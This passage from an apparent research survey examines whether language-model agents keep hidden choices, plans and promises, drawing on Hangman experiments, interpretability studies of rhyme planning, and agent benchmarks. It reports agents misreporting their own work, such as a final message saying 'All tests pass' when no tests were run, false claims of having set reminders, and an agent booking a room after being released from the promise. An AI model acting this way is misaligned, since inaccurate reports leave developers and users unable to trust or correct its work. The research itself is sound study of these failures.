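| All its earlier private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
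| Private notes, updated after every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Private notes, updated when the model chooses | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |

When the models had only the public conversation to go on, they nearly always failed. GPT-OSS 20B tended to deny every candidate, including the word it had revealed in another copy, while GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several. Four existing memory systems did no better at Hangman because the notes they retrieved didn't include the secret word, which nobody had said. The notes instead recorded details such as the player wanting to guess the letter "h" or the game allowing six lives.

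The remedy was to give the model a short block of text hidden from the player. After each turn, a separate call to the model updated this block using that turn's reasoning, before the reasoning disappeared. In one game, the notes contained the secret ("puzzle"), the guessed letters and the number of lives left. The notes usually stayed under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning.

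Letting the model decide when to write worked less well, especially for Qwen3 32B. Having somewhere to write did not always help. In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret illness while a medical student asked about symptoms. Private notes updated every turn raised GPT-OSS 120B from 26% to as much as 96%, but Qwen3 32B, which had a strong tendency to give the illness away, never got beyond 20%. It scored 16% when it kept all its reasoning.

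The private notes restored a choice that the player could not see, but they are still writing, and the agent kept the choice as it would any other written plan. Private reasoning is similar when the harness keeps it. The coding agent could choose a fix in its reasoning, leave it out of the plan, and keep consulting that choice until the harness dropped the reasoning.

On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also tried the game informally on ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini with Gemini 3, and Claude with Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's reasoning summary gave the word as "GALAXY" in the first turn. When the player guessed the letter A, Gemini replied that there was no A, and its summary now gave the word as "JUNGLE". When challenged, all three chatbots admitted to having no stored word, although the challenge had invited them to admit it. One game with each is only an illustration, and the result may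 depend on the product as much as on the model. A chat service that kept the reasoning from the first turn might have continued with "GALAXY".

### Does not, or cannot?

These models did not keep a hidden choice. Both groups of researchers also claim that the design of the models or of the chat interface prevents this. Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof. Suppose the board shows six blanks, both "planet" and "puzzle" fit, and the player asks whether there is an A. A host whose word is "planet" must say yes with probability one, and a host whose word is "puzzle" must say yes with probability zero. A model whose only input is the conversation cannot do both, because the conversation is the same in each case and so the probability of a yes is the same too.

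The proof assumes that the host could be holding either word given the same conversation, so it doesn't apply to a host that always picks "planet". Such a host's replies are always consistent and depend only on what the player has said and what is on the board, and a player who doesn't know that it always picks "planet" can't tell what the word is. Baldelli and colleagues note that a model under greedy decoding, given the same prompt, would settle on a single secret.

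A less predictable host could let the choice depend on the exact wording of its opening message. For example, the secret might be "planet" if it wrote "I'm thinking of a word" and "puzzle" if it wrote "I've got one". Since sampling varies the wording, the secret would vary from game to game. The model could work out the word while processing its opening message, store it in the key–value cache and use it at every later guess. The experiments with inserted words in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggest that models draw on earlier internal states when judging what they meant to say.

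So the choice held by a model of this kind cannot differ between two runs with exactly the same text, but the model could still hold a choice that appears nowhere in the text. It is unclear whether ordinary training would ever produce a model that does this, and the tested models show no sign of it.

Resampling, as in the earlier thought experiment, could test whether the coding agent has made a hidden choice. Suppose the developer asks it to choose one of the two fixes without saying which, and to write the test first. An experimenter then restarts the agent many times from that point. If it rewrites the rounding function in half the runs and rounds at the end in the other half, it had not settled on either fix, because every run started from the same internal state. If it uses the same fix every time, it may have made a choice or may simply prefer that fix. To tell these apart, the experimenter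 could change some irrelevant wording early in the conversation and repeat the test. An agent that simply prefers one fix should still use it, but if the choice was arbitrary, the new wording might lead the agent to use the other fix in every run.

### Planning a rhyme

The evidence for unwritten plans is better within a single response. It starts with an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic published in 2025. Given the line of verse "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line.

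Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the Plan?* that when experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the last one changed too, since "like a starving" didn't fit before "habit". The experimenters could also insert a feature for "green" and get a line that ended in "green", even though it doesn't rhyme. Maar and colleagues object that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot check.

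Later work separates two things that happen in the example. In forward planning, the model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require both before they call something latent planning. They show how easy it is to mistake other cases for planning with a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", but it would write "is" in any case, so the representation doesn't affect the output until the last word.

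Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models from 2025, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and to write "an" rather than "a", the model has to anticipate the noun. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

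Hanna and Ameisen then looked inside the models for features that represented the coming noun. When they switched these features off, the models that had been writing "an" correctly did so less often. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, it often got the article right, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They also tested whether the "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" directly, without planning. They repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, and the effects were much weaker, so the noun feature seems to work largely through other features that select the article.

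This plan is one word long. The same models showed less planning on rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and boosted the features for another sound. In the larger models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The words in the middle of the line also changed, but they did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words had.

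The models appear to start the second line with little information about how it will end. Near the end of the line, they retrieve the sound from the first line and choose a word that rhymes with it.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ask at which position in the text a model stores information about the coming rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, released in 2024 and 2025, with up to 70 billion parameters. The two positions that matter are the last word of the first line, such as "fright", and the line break after it, which is the last thing the model processes before it starts the second line.

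They first trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at one position. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. This does not establish that the model planned the rhyme, because it may have routinely copied the sound of "fright" to the line break and never used that copy later.

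To find out, Ma and Rui used activation patching. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" but replaced its internal state at one position with the state from a run in which the line ended in "fear". If the model uses the information at that position, the second line it writes should rhyme with "fear". Replacing the state at the line break had this effect in 67% of runs for Gemma-3-27B and in 7% or fewer for each of the other 13 models. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the state at the word "fright" itself had the same effect about three times in four.

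Information about the rhyme was therefore present at the line break in several models, but only Gemma-3-27B used it much there. In that model, five attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) were mainly responsible for moving the rhyme information between tokens. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 67% could be inaccurate, but the gap between 67% and 7% is probably too large to come from the choice of prompts alone.

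Maar and colleagues reach a much bolder conclusion from similar experiments on 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present even in the smallest models they tried. They computed the average difference between a model's internal states for two rhyming sounds and added it at a single position to steer the model. Without steering, one model followed a line about a house of "reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards words like "rain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

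The disagreement is mostly about which steering position gives evidence of a plan. All 23 models changed their rhyme when Maar and colleagues steered them at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, which fits Ma and Rui's result closely, though Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2. But the last word of the first line is the word to be rhymed with. Changing the model's internal state there is much like changing which word it read, and a model that looked back for the rhyme only when producing the rhyming word would respond the same way. Steering at that position therefore confirms only the undisputed point that the model uses the first line to choose its rhyme.

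Maar and colleagues also base an argument on the words before the rhyme. They took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model complete what was left. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" contains no hint that a rhyme is due, so if the model still tended to finish it with a word like "trick", the line must have been leading there. Every model produced the rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

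This seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's finding, but the two tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place when they checked whether the steered words suited the new rhyme. The model could still use that line to find the rhyme, so any help from the middle of the line would have been hard to detect. They also changed only the rhyme features their search rule picked out, and they say it missed many. Maar and colleagues' test isolates the middle of the line better. Plausibly, the words before a rhyme often prepare for it to some extent in many models, even if few models set up a separate plan at the line break.

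Studies also disagree because they differ on what the model is supposed to be planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024, which answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for a feature that represented a specific later word and, when suppressed, changed both that word and the ones before it. They found none. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the researchers call this improvisation. A model that was aiming for a particular sound but had not chosen a word could fail their test and pass Maar and colleagues' test.

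Maar and colleagues also found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that, throughout the second line, attend to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. They ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from a steered run, which reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four examples. Since attention reads from the key–value cache, the cache in this case carried a plan that the text did not state, over the length of one line.

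### From verse to code

Rhymes are convenient for experiments because it is clear where the planned word has to go. Coding is closer to what agents do, and Nainani and colleagues applied their test to 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve. In one, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from 0, so the finished code tells the sorting function to use item 1. A feature for that "1" was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, left out the sorting rule and produced a program that failed.

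In another task, a feature for a later "2" helped the model choose a direct formula over a recursive one. This small decision about method is a little like choosing between two ways to fix the invoices. But the model switched between planning and improvising from one task to the next, and sometimes from one token to the next. Some cases were impossible to classify because the supposedly planned word already appeared in the prompt.

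The grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues uses a task closer to one with many steps, but Ma and Rui's result is a reason to be careful when interpreting the internal representations that the grid-world study examined. A representation of the route ahead would be a plan only if changing it changed the later moves.

### What could a plan for one line do?

Latent planning fits means–end reasoning best of the four roles in the earlier checklist. When the model wrote "like a starving" on the way to "rabbit", reaching "rabbit" was the end and the earlier words were the means. The programming example is similar, because the comma was useful only if a sorting rule was going to follow.

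There is also some filtering, since a line being written to end in "rabbit" leaves out wordings that could only end in "habit". This filtering is weak, though, because the features for both words were active at the same time in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

It is harder to tell whether a model keeps a plan once it has formed one. When Hanna and Ameisen gave models the second line of a couplet, written under steering, but stopped steering them, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The models may have kept their plan, but they could also have looked up the rhyme again in the first line, and a test that leaves that line visible can't separate these explanations. Deleting the first line after the model has processed it would not help, because the model would then compute its internal states from the shorter text.

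A more promising method is to leave the first line alone and interfere with the second. An experimenter could let Gemma-3-27B begin the second line, identify the rhyme word it was planning, and then insert either an adjective that still allowed that word or a phrase that made it impossible to use sensibly. A model with something like conditional release would still use the planned word in the first case and switch to another rhyme in the second. Patching and steering don't test this, because they change the plan itself without giving the model a reason to drop it.

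## Do agents carry out the plans and promises they write?

The unwritten plans that researchers have found in language models cover a line of verse or a few tokens of code. For anything longer, such as the three steps for fixing the invoices, an agent normally has to write its plan down. Researchers can then compare what it wrote with what it did.

### Declared and executed plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had models choose one of four kinds of plan before starting a task:

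- In a predefined plan, the agent writes every step in advance and does not change them.
- In a sequential plan, it carries out one step, looks at the result, and revises the remaining steps if necessary.
- In a hierarchical plan, it splits the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
- In a search plan, it writes several candidate plans, tries each one, and has a judge pick the best attempt.

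The plan to fix the invoices would be predefined if the agent had to carry out step two regardless of the test result, and sequential if it could replace that step.

They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs). In the main test of plan-following, the model wrote a plan and the harness put it in the prompt of an ordinary agent loop. The agent could read the plan at every step, but nothing made it follow the plan.

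A program then discarded anything in each plan that wasn't an action and matched the remaining steps to what the agent did. An agent counted as keeping its plan only if it carried out every step in the declared order, although it could do other things in between. By this standard, an agent would have kept its plan if it read the currency code before rewriting the rounding function, but not if it repaired the currency code instead, even for a good reason.

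The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent kept its plan:

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

Outside WebArena, agents broke their plans more often than they kept them. They completed longer plans less often, partly because missing a single step is enough to fail. If an agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step, it would complete a four-step plan 41% of the time (0.8⁴) and a seven-step plan 21% (0.8⁷). DeepSeek's results on ALFWorld are similar, with 37% of plans completed at four or five steps and 21% at six or seven. Gemma's rate fell from 50% to 5%, which is too steep for a constant chance per step. Perhaps its longer plans were too detailed, or it wrote them for harder tasks.

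All these rates are rough. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and their agreement with the program had kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed about as poorly with each other, at 0.35. Judging whether an agent has carried out a plan is apparently hard, even with the plan and the actions side by side.

Oota and colleagues also built programs that enforced each kind of plan. The next table compares the percentage of tasks the models solved without a plan, with a plan in the prompt, and with two kinds of enforced plan:

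| Tasks and model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Predefined plan, enforced | Hierarchical plan, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44 | 48 | 56 | 84 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 54 | 54 | 55 | 71 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 11 | 15 | 52 | 60 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38 | 36 | 37 | 44 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 18 | 22 | 30 | 33 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma | 13 | 13 | 25 | 29 |

Having a plan in the prompt made little difference to success. Enforcing a plan helped more. The paper's headline result is that DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92%, but this was with search plans, which allow several attempts at each task, used on every task. When DeepSeek chose the kind of plan itself, it reached 72%.

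The predefined plans are the closest test of whether sticking to a plan helps, because the agent had to follow them without revision. They helped Gemma a lot but hardly helped DeepSeek on SWE-bench or Qwen on ALFWorld. The larger gains from hierarchical plans may come from dividing the work rather than from sticking to the plan.

Even under enforcement, agents did not always finish their plans. With predefined plans on ALFWorld, they completed 86% to 93% of the steps before reaching the action limit, and completed the whole plan in 54% to 73% of tasks. With sequential plans they completed every step, but this is weaker evidence of follow-through because they could rewrite later steps as they went.

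Agents also often succeeded without keeping their plans. With a plan in the prompt, Qwen solved 54% of the ALFWorld tasks but kept its plan in only 24% of runs. If both figures cover the same runs, it solved at least 30% of the tasks while breaking its plan. It may still have been committed to the goal in those runs. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, the scoring program tests commitment to φ = "I have carried out these steps". An agent committed instead to φ = "the mug is in the cupboard" has no reason to search a second drawer once it has found the mug in the first.

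### Plans, logs and reports in ordinary work

The agents in that experiment wrote plans because the experimenters asked for them. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied plans that coding agents wrote for real developers. They analysed 5,851 recorded sessions, about 83% of them with Claude Code. For each session, they compared the plan, the log of the agent's tool calls, and the agent's final message to the developer.

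To compare them, they reduced each record to a sequence of broad action types, such as reading, writing and executing. For a plan *P* and a log *L*, they defined divergence as

Div(*P*, *L*) = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|.

|*P*| is the number of steps in the plan. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of actions that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if every planned action type appears in the log in the right order, and 1 if none does.

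The invoice plan is to write the test, rewrite the rounding function and run the suite, which becomes "write, write, execute". Suppose the agent instead writes the test, runs it, reads the currency code, repairs that code and runs the suite. The log is then "write, execute, read, write, execute", which contains "write, write, execute" in order, so the divergence is 0 even though the agent never changed the rounding function. Because the measure compares only the types of action and their order, it will miss many abandoned steps.

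Agents still diverged from their plans often. In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, mean divergence was 0.36, and agents never carried out about 28% of the planned steps. This may not have done much harm, because developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later when divergence was high, though the measure may be too coarse to detect harmful departures. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the result fits the view of the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued in the 1980s that plans are resources for action and do not control it.

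It was not always clear what counted as an agent's plan. In 535 sessions, the agent both filled in a task list and described plans in prose, and the two matched poorly. The task lists usually came early and followed the developer's request, while the prose came after the agent had read some code and covered the next few steps. Bratman would expect something like this, because he thinks an agent should start with a partial plan and work out the details later. Someone who treats the task list as the whole plan may therefore mistake added detail for a departure from the plan.

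The agents' own reports are not reliable records of what they did. A typical session had 59 actions and a final message with four claims. On average, the messages mentioned about one action in eleven. Any useful summary leaves out a lot, so claims that the log does not support are a more serious problem than omissions. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it claimed to have created a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such action.

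It is unclear how common such claims are. A person checked 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle and found support in the log for only 36, while a language model had accepted 66 of the same claims. The 99 claims are not a representative sample, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about the overall rate.

They also found that the more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. This pattern would make reports most misleading when developers most need them, but part of it follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out its whole plan, the log contains the plan, so any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The report then cannot resemble the plan more than it resembles the log. The further the agent departs from the plan, the larger the gap between the two resemblances can be. Some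 correlation could therefore appear even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports.

The reasoning an agent writes before it acts can accompany a choice without producing it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but gave other reasons for choosing it. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that this often changed the answer on some tasks but rarely did on others. Results from later models are also mixed. DeepSeek-R1 apparently needed its written reasoning for the card trick of Huang and colleagues, whereas the model in the grid world of Okcu and colleagues had often settled on a move well before its reasoning ended. If the coding agent writes "the rounding function looks fine, so I'll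 check the currency code", an experimenter would have to change that sentence and see whether the action changed before treating the sentence as the reason for the action.

### Doing something later

The coding agent can start step two as soon as it finishes step one. Often, though, an agent has to wait for the right moment, for example if the developer wants the fix deployed only after the finance team has closed the month's accounts. Psychologists call the ability to remember to do something at the right time prospective memory.

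*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this by taking eight models through a simulated week with 80 steps. At each step, the agent read a short scene, chose an everyday activity such as pouring coffee, and decided whether any of its pending tasks was due. Some tasks depended on the time, such as taking medicine at 21:00, and others on an event, such as booking an appointment when a slot opened. The menu of actions also included decoys. For some tasks, the agent had to check a source like the clock or its email because the scene gave no sign that the task was due.

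The score penalises both missed and mistimed actions. If TP is the number of due actions the agent took, FP the number of actions it took that were not due, and FN the number of due actions it missed, the score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

With no special help, the eight models scored 60% on average, which is what an agent would score if it took six of ten due actions and four others that weren't due (12/20). GPT-5.4 scored 72.5%, GPT-5.3-Codex 78.9%, and the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, 42%.

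Liu and Gabriel then let the agents keep a running to-do list in the context window, with each task's expected cue and status. The average rose only to 62.8%, a smaller gain than we would expect if agents were failing only because they lost their intentions. With the list, the agents took fewer actions that were not due (134 across the eight runs, down from 199), but they did no better on tasks that came up on one day and fell due on another, carrying out 21 of 56 with the list and 25 without it. The list helped Llama 3.3 70B and most of the smaller models, made little difference to GPT-5.4, and lowered the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large.

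Agents did slightly better, averaging 65.1%, when they could choose whether to receive periodic reminders to check for changes. (The abstract gives 65.1% as GPT-5.4's score, but GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% with these optional reminders.) Automatic reminders every half hour lowered the average to 57.8%, because agents took many more actions that were not due. Even with the automatic reminders, agents carried out only about 16% of the tasks that depended on checking a hidden source other than the clock.

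These failures look more like weak means–end reasoning than dropped intentions. An agent that intends to book an appointment when a slot opens has to check the booking page from time to time to know when one has. A BDI program with the intention in its plan store would also miss the appointment if it never checked. Similarly, *TriggerBench* (2026) reports that models could still retrieve information almost perfectly from 100,000 tokens of text when asked, but that their ability to act on it unprompted declined sharply.

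All these tasks came from the scenario, so the results provide little evidence about whether agents stick to their own decisions. When an agent fails to do an assigned task, it may never have adopted the intention, or it may have adopted it and missed the cue.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

If the agent tells the developer "I'll deploy the fix when the accounts close", it has made a promise as well as a plan. Researchers on multi-agent systems call the resulting obligation a social commitment. Tang and colleagues write it as

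*c* = ⟨*x*, *y*, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩,

where *x* is the debtor (here the agent), *y* the creditor (the developer), φ the condition for acting (the closing of the accounts), α the action owed (the deployment), ρ whatever would release the agent, such as the developer saying that she no longer wants the fix, and δ the period for acting, perhaps the rest of the day.

This obligation does not depend on the agent's own attitudes, as persistence in a plan does, so it remains even if the agent forgets its promise. The coding agent could therefore have a social commitment to deploy the fix without any lasting intention to do so. It could also intend to tidy up the test file without being obliged to anyone to do so.

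Tang and colleagues collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They gave these to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters under five setups. A reply could fail in three ways. It could make an empty promise, which nothing in the setup could carry out. It could falsely claim that the agent had already done something, such as setting a reminder. Or it could promise something feasible without calling the tool needed to do it, which they call an unanchored promise.

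| What the agent had | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| A clock, a calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| The basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| The basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

These figures are for models that knew which tools they had but had no information about whether they would run again after the conversation. The 45.9% failure rate without tools consisted of 37.2 percentage points of empty promises and 8.7 of false claims. The automatic checker sometimes classified a reply as a failure when human annotators did not. Tang and colleagues corrected for these errors, but not for the failures the checker missed, and estimated that the rate was at least 31.5%.

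Promises are also much more likely in the benchmark than in ordinary use, because every request asks for something to happen later. About half the requests came from templates, and these produced far more failures than requests from real voice assistants or customer support. In a large sample of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the checker flagged only 2.7 empty promises per thousand replies, and people who examined 49 of them confirmed seven.

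GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of replies when it had no tools. It usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted. However, GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled the replies, including its own, and the human annotators checked only replies from the four open-weight models. The 4.4% figure therefore has no independent check and could be too low, but the gap between 45.9% and 4.4% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

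Some empty promises may be honest mistakes. A model without the information that it will stop running when the conversation ends could intend to send a reminder tomorrow, just as a person can intend to catch a train without knowing it has been cancelled. To test this, Tang and colleagues explicitly told the models that they could act only when the user sent a message and would not remember the conversation. When the models had no tools, the failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%, so missing information seems to explain a good part of the problem. The remaining failures are harder to explain as honest mistakes, because the models had been given the relevant facts and still made false promises or claims.

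Unanchored promises are better evidence about intention. If an agent has a scheduler and intends to remind the user tomorrow, it has to call the scheduler now, because otherwise it won't be running when the time comes. Means–end coherence requires this kind of step. The open-weight models usually made the call, but they left it out for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. That figure excludes replies in which the model was mainly asking for missing details, such as the time of the reminder.

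When the models had a scheduler, the rate of promises made without the necessary call ranged from zero for Gemma 4 12B to 9.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't match the abstract's claim that such promises remain in every model. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 1.2%, with a margin of error that includes zero. Telling the models when they would run again did not reduce the problem. Llama was also the model most likely to call the scheduler when it had one, so a model can be ready both to make promises and to follow through on them.

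### Who can cancel a promise?

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied promises that the agent could keep. In their simulated workplace chat, a team member asks the agent to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a meeting room when the agenda is final. The agent promises to do so. Later someone tells it not to, and then an automatic message announces that the agenda is final.

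Only Alice, someone she has named to decide for her, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the agent from its promise to book the room. An agent can therefore go wrong by booking the room after Alice has cancelled, or by dropping the booking because a colleague with no right to cancel it said to. Some agents also fail to book the room when nobody has cancelled, so that case serves as a baseline.

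The table gives the rates for agents whose instructions had no policy about cancellation:

| Model | Acts after the person owed cancels directly | Drops the promise, without asking, after someone with no right cancels | Drops it when nobody cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 61% | 64% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 64% | 31% |
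| GPT-6 Luna | 8% | 58% | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

Llama dropped the promise just as often when nobody had said anything about it, so its 61% mostly reflects forgetting rather than obedience to whoever spoke last. Some of the baseline failures occurred because the agent was told to post an announcement but wasn't given the text, and several models replied with a request for the text instead of posting.

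GPT-6.1 Sol's 28% combines results that differed between plain cancellations and hints. When a colleague told it directly not to go ahead, it dropped the promise in 83% of runs. When a colleague only hinted that Alice no longer needed the room, it asked her first in 92% of runs. With a policy stating who could cancel, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B mostly checked with Alice before dropping the promise. Qwen3.5-9B still acted after Alice had cancelled, even with the policy.

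When Alice cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B replied "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", and then booked the room a few turns later when the agenda was final. Its actions resemble those of Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent, which keeps going until it believes it has succeeded. But its messages don't fit that description, because a blindly committed agent would have had no reason to agree to stop.

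Wei and colleagues conclude that the model loses track of its release from a promise, and an experiment with notes supports this. Without notes, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 67% of the promises that Alice or her delegate had released it from, and Gemma carried out 53%. With a note after every message recording only that the promise was open and owed to Alice, the rates were 63% for Qwen3.5-9B and 74% for Gemma. When the note also recorded the release, the rates fell to 24% for Qwen3.5-9B and 32% for Gemma.

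The agents could also keep these notes themselves, in a ledger of promises. Qwen3.5-9B then carried out only 6% of the promises it had been released from, and Gemma 4%. But both also recorded cancellations by people with no right to cancel, so they dropped far more promises they still owed. Combining the ledger with the policy worked better than either alone, especially for GPT-6 Luna, which handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

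An agent that drops a promise because of a colleague's message doesn't necessarily have weak persistence. Suppose its goal of booking the room depends on the escape condition *q*, "the team still needs the room". If a colleague tells it not to book the room, it has some reason to think *q* is false. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent that comes to believe *q* is false can drop the goal and still have been committed to it. But it still owes Alice the booking, because the colleague could not release it from the promise. Its mistake is about what it owes rather than how firmly it holds its intentions.

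The experimenters wrote the agent's promise and used the same words in every run. This makes the runs easy to compare, but the agent never decided to book the room. The experiment tests how a model treats a promise that was written for it and placed in its earlier message, which may differ from how it treats a promise it wrote itself.

### What can a kept or broken plan show?

An agent that carries out its plan may simply have done what it would have done anyway. Oota and colleagues' models also attempted every task without a plan, so one could check this by scoring those runs against the plans the same model wrote for the same tasks. With a plan, DeepSeek's runs matched its ALFWorld plans 27% of the time. If its runs without a plan matched them 20% of the time, most of that 27% would be no evidence that the plan guided it, whereas a 2% match would mean the plan made a large difference.

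A broken plan is just as ambiguous. An agent that intended to follow the plan may have forgotten it, run out of steps, reached the goal early, or found good evidence against the next step, as the coding agent did when its test failed.

Not every broken plan can be excused this way, because plans are also supposed to help people coordinate, as Bratman stressed. Suppose an agent says it will rewrite the rounding function, and a colleague leaves that function alone as a result. If the agent completes only a quarter of its plans as written, the colleague will usually have waited for nothing. Even if there is a good explanation for each departure, plans that fail this often cannot do much to coordinate work. The colleague might still be able to rely on the agent to get the invoice total right, so an agent can be dependable about its ends even when its statements about how it will achieve them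 are very unreliable.

An agent can keep a promise without any lasting intention. If it promises a user a reminder the next morning and makes one call to a scheduler, the scheduler can send the reminder even if the model has kept no trace of the conversation. A person who sets an alarm also relies on a machine, but if she notices that the alarm has failed, she will look for another way to get up on time. One could test the agent similarly by having the scheduler report an error in a later turn, without mentioning the promise, and comparing what the agent does with what it does in runs where it never promised anything.

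## What do measurements labelled "commitment" track?

Researchers who measure "commitment" in language models rarely compare runs where the agent made a decision with runs where it did not. Some compare the model's internal states across runs or look for when an answer stops changing. Others vary how far an agent plans beyond what it has seen. Their results are often informative, but a high score can come from something other than an agent keeping to its plan.

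### Similar states in repeated runs

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had an agent answer the same question ten times and measured how similar its internal states were at a given step. If the states are alike, the runs may have settled into the same course. They call this representational commitment. For *n* runs, the formula is

Sim = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ cos(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ), summed over all pairs of runs *i* < *j*.

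Here **h**ᵢ is a list of 8,192 numbers that describes the state of one layer of the network at the last token of the step in run *i*. The cosine is 1 if two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Sim is the average cosine over all pairs of runs (45 pairs for ten runs).

The agent ran on Llama-3.1-70B and answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, half of which required it to look up at least two pieces of information. Mehta and Datta measured how stable its behaviour was by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps per run by the mean. Runs of 12 and 13 steps count as stable by this measure, but not runs of 5 and 25.

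At step 4, questions with more similar states also had more uniform run lengths (*r* = −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation). Mehta and Datta found this correlation by searching 55 combinations of step and layer, and it remained significant after correction for the number of combinations. They found stronger correlations with another model, Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65), and with Llama on a second set of questions (−0.83).

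The network computes its state at step 4 from the whole transcript, including the documents the agent has retrieved, so two runs that retrieved the same article will have similar states even if neither has decided anything. Mehta and Datta checked for this, and overlap in the retrieved text predicted stable behaviour much better than the internal states did (*r* = −0.63). When they controlled for the text, the correlation for internal states fell to 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero. They ran this check only for Llama on HotpotQA, but the larger correlations elsewhere could have the same explanation.

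The correlation also depended on how difficult the questions were. It was −0.57 for easy questions and −0.02 for hard ones, where it would be most useful to know whether an agent has settled too early.

Similar states did not mean the agent was right, either. On 62 questions the agent was correct in at least 80% of runs, and the average similarity was 0.903. On another 21 it was nearly always wrong but usually gave the same wrong answer, and the average similarity was 0.932. This difference could be due to chance. Run lengths varied about twice as much in the second group, although its states were at least as similar.

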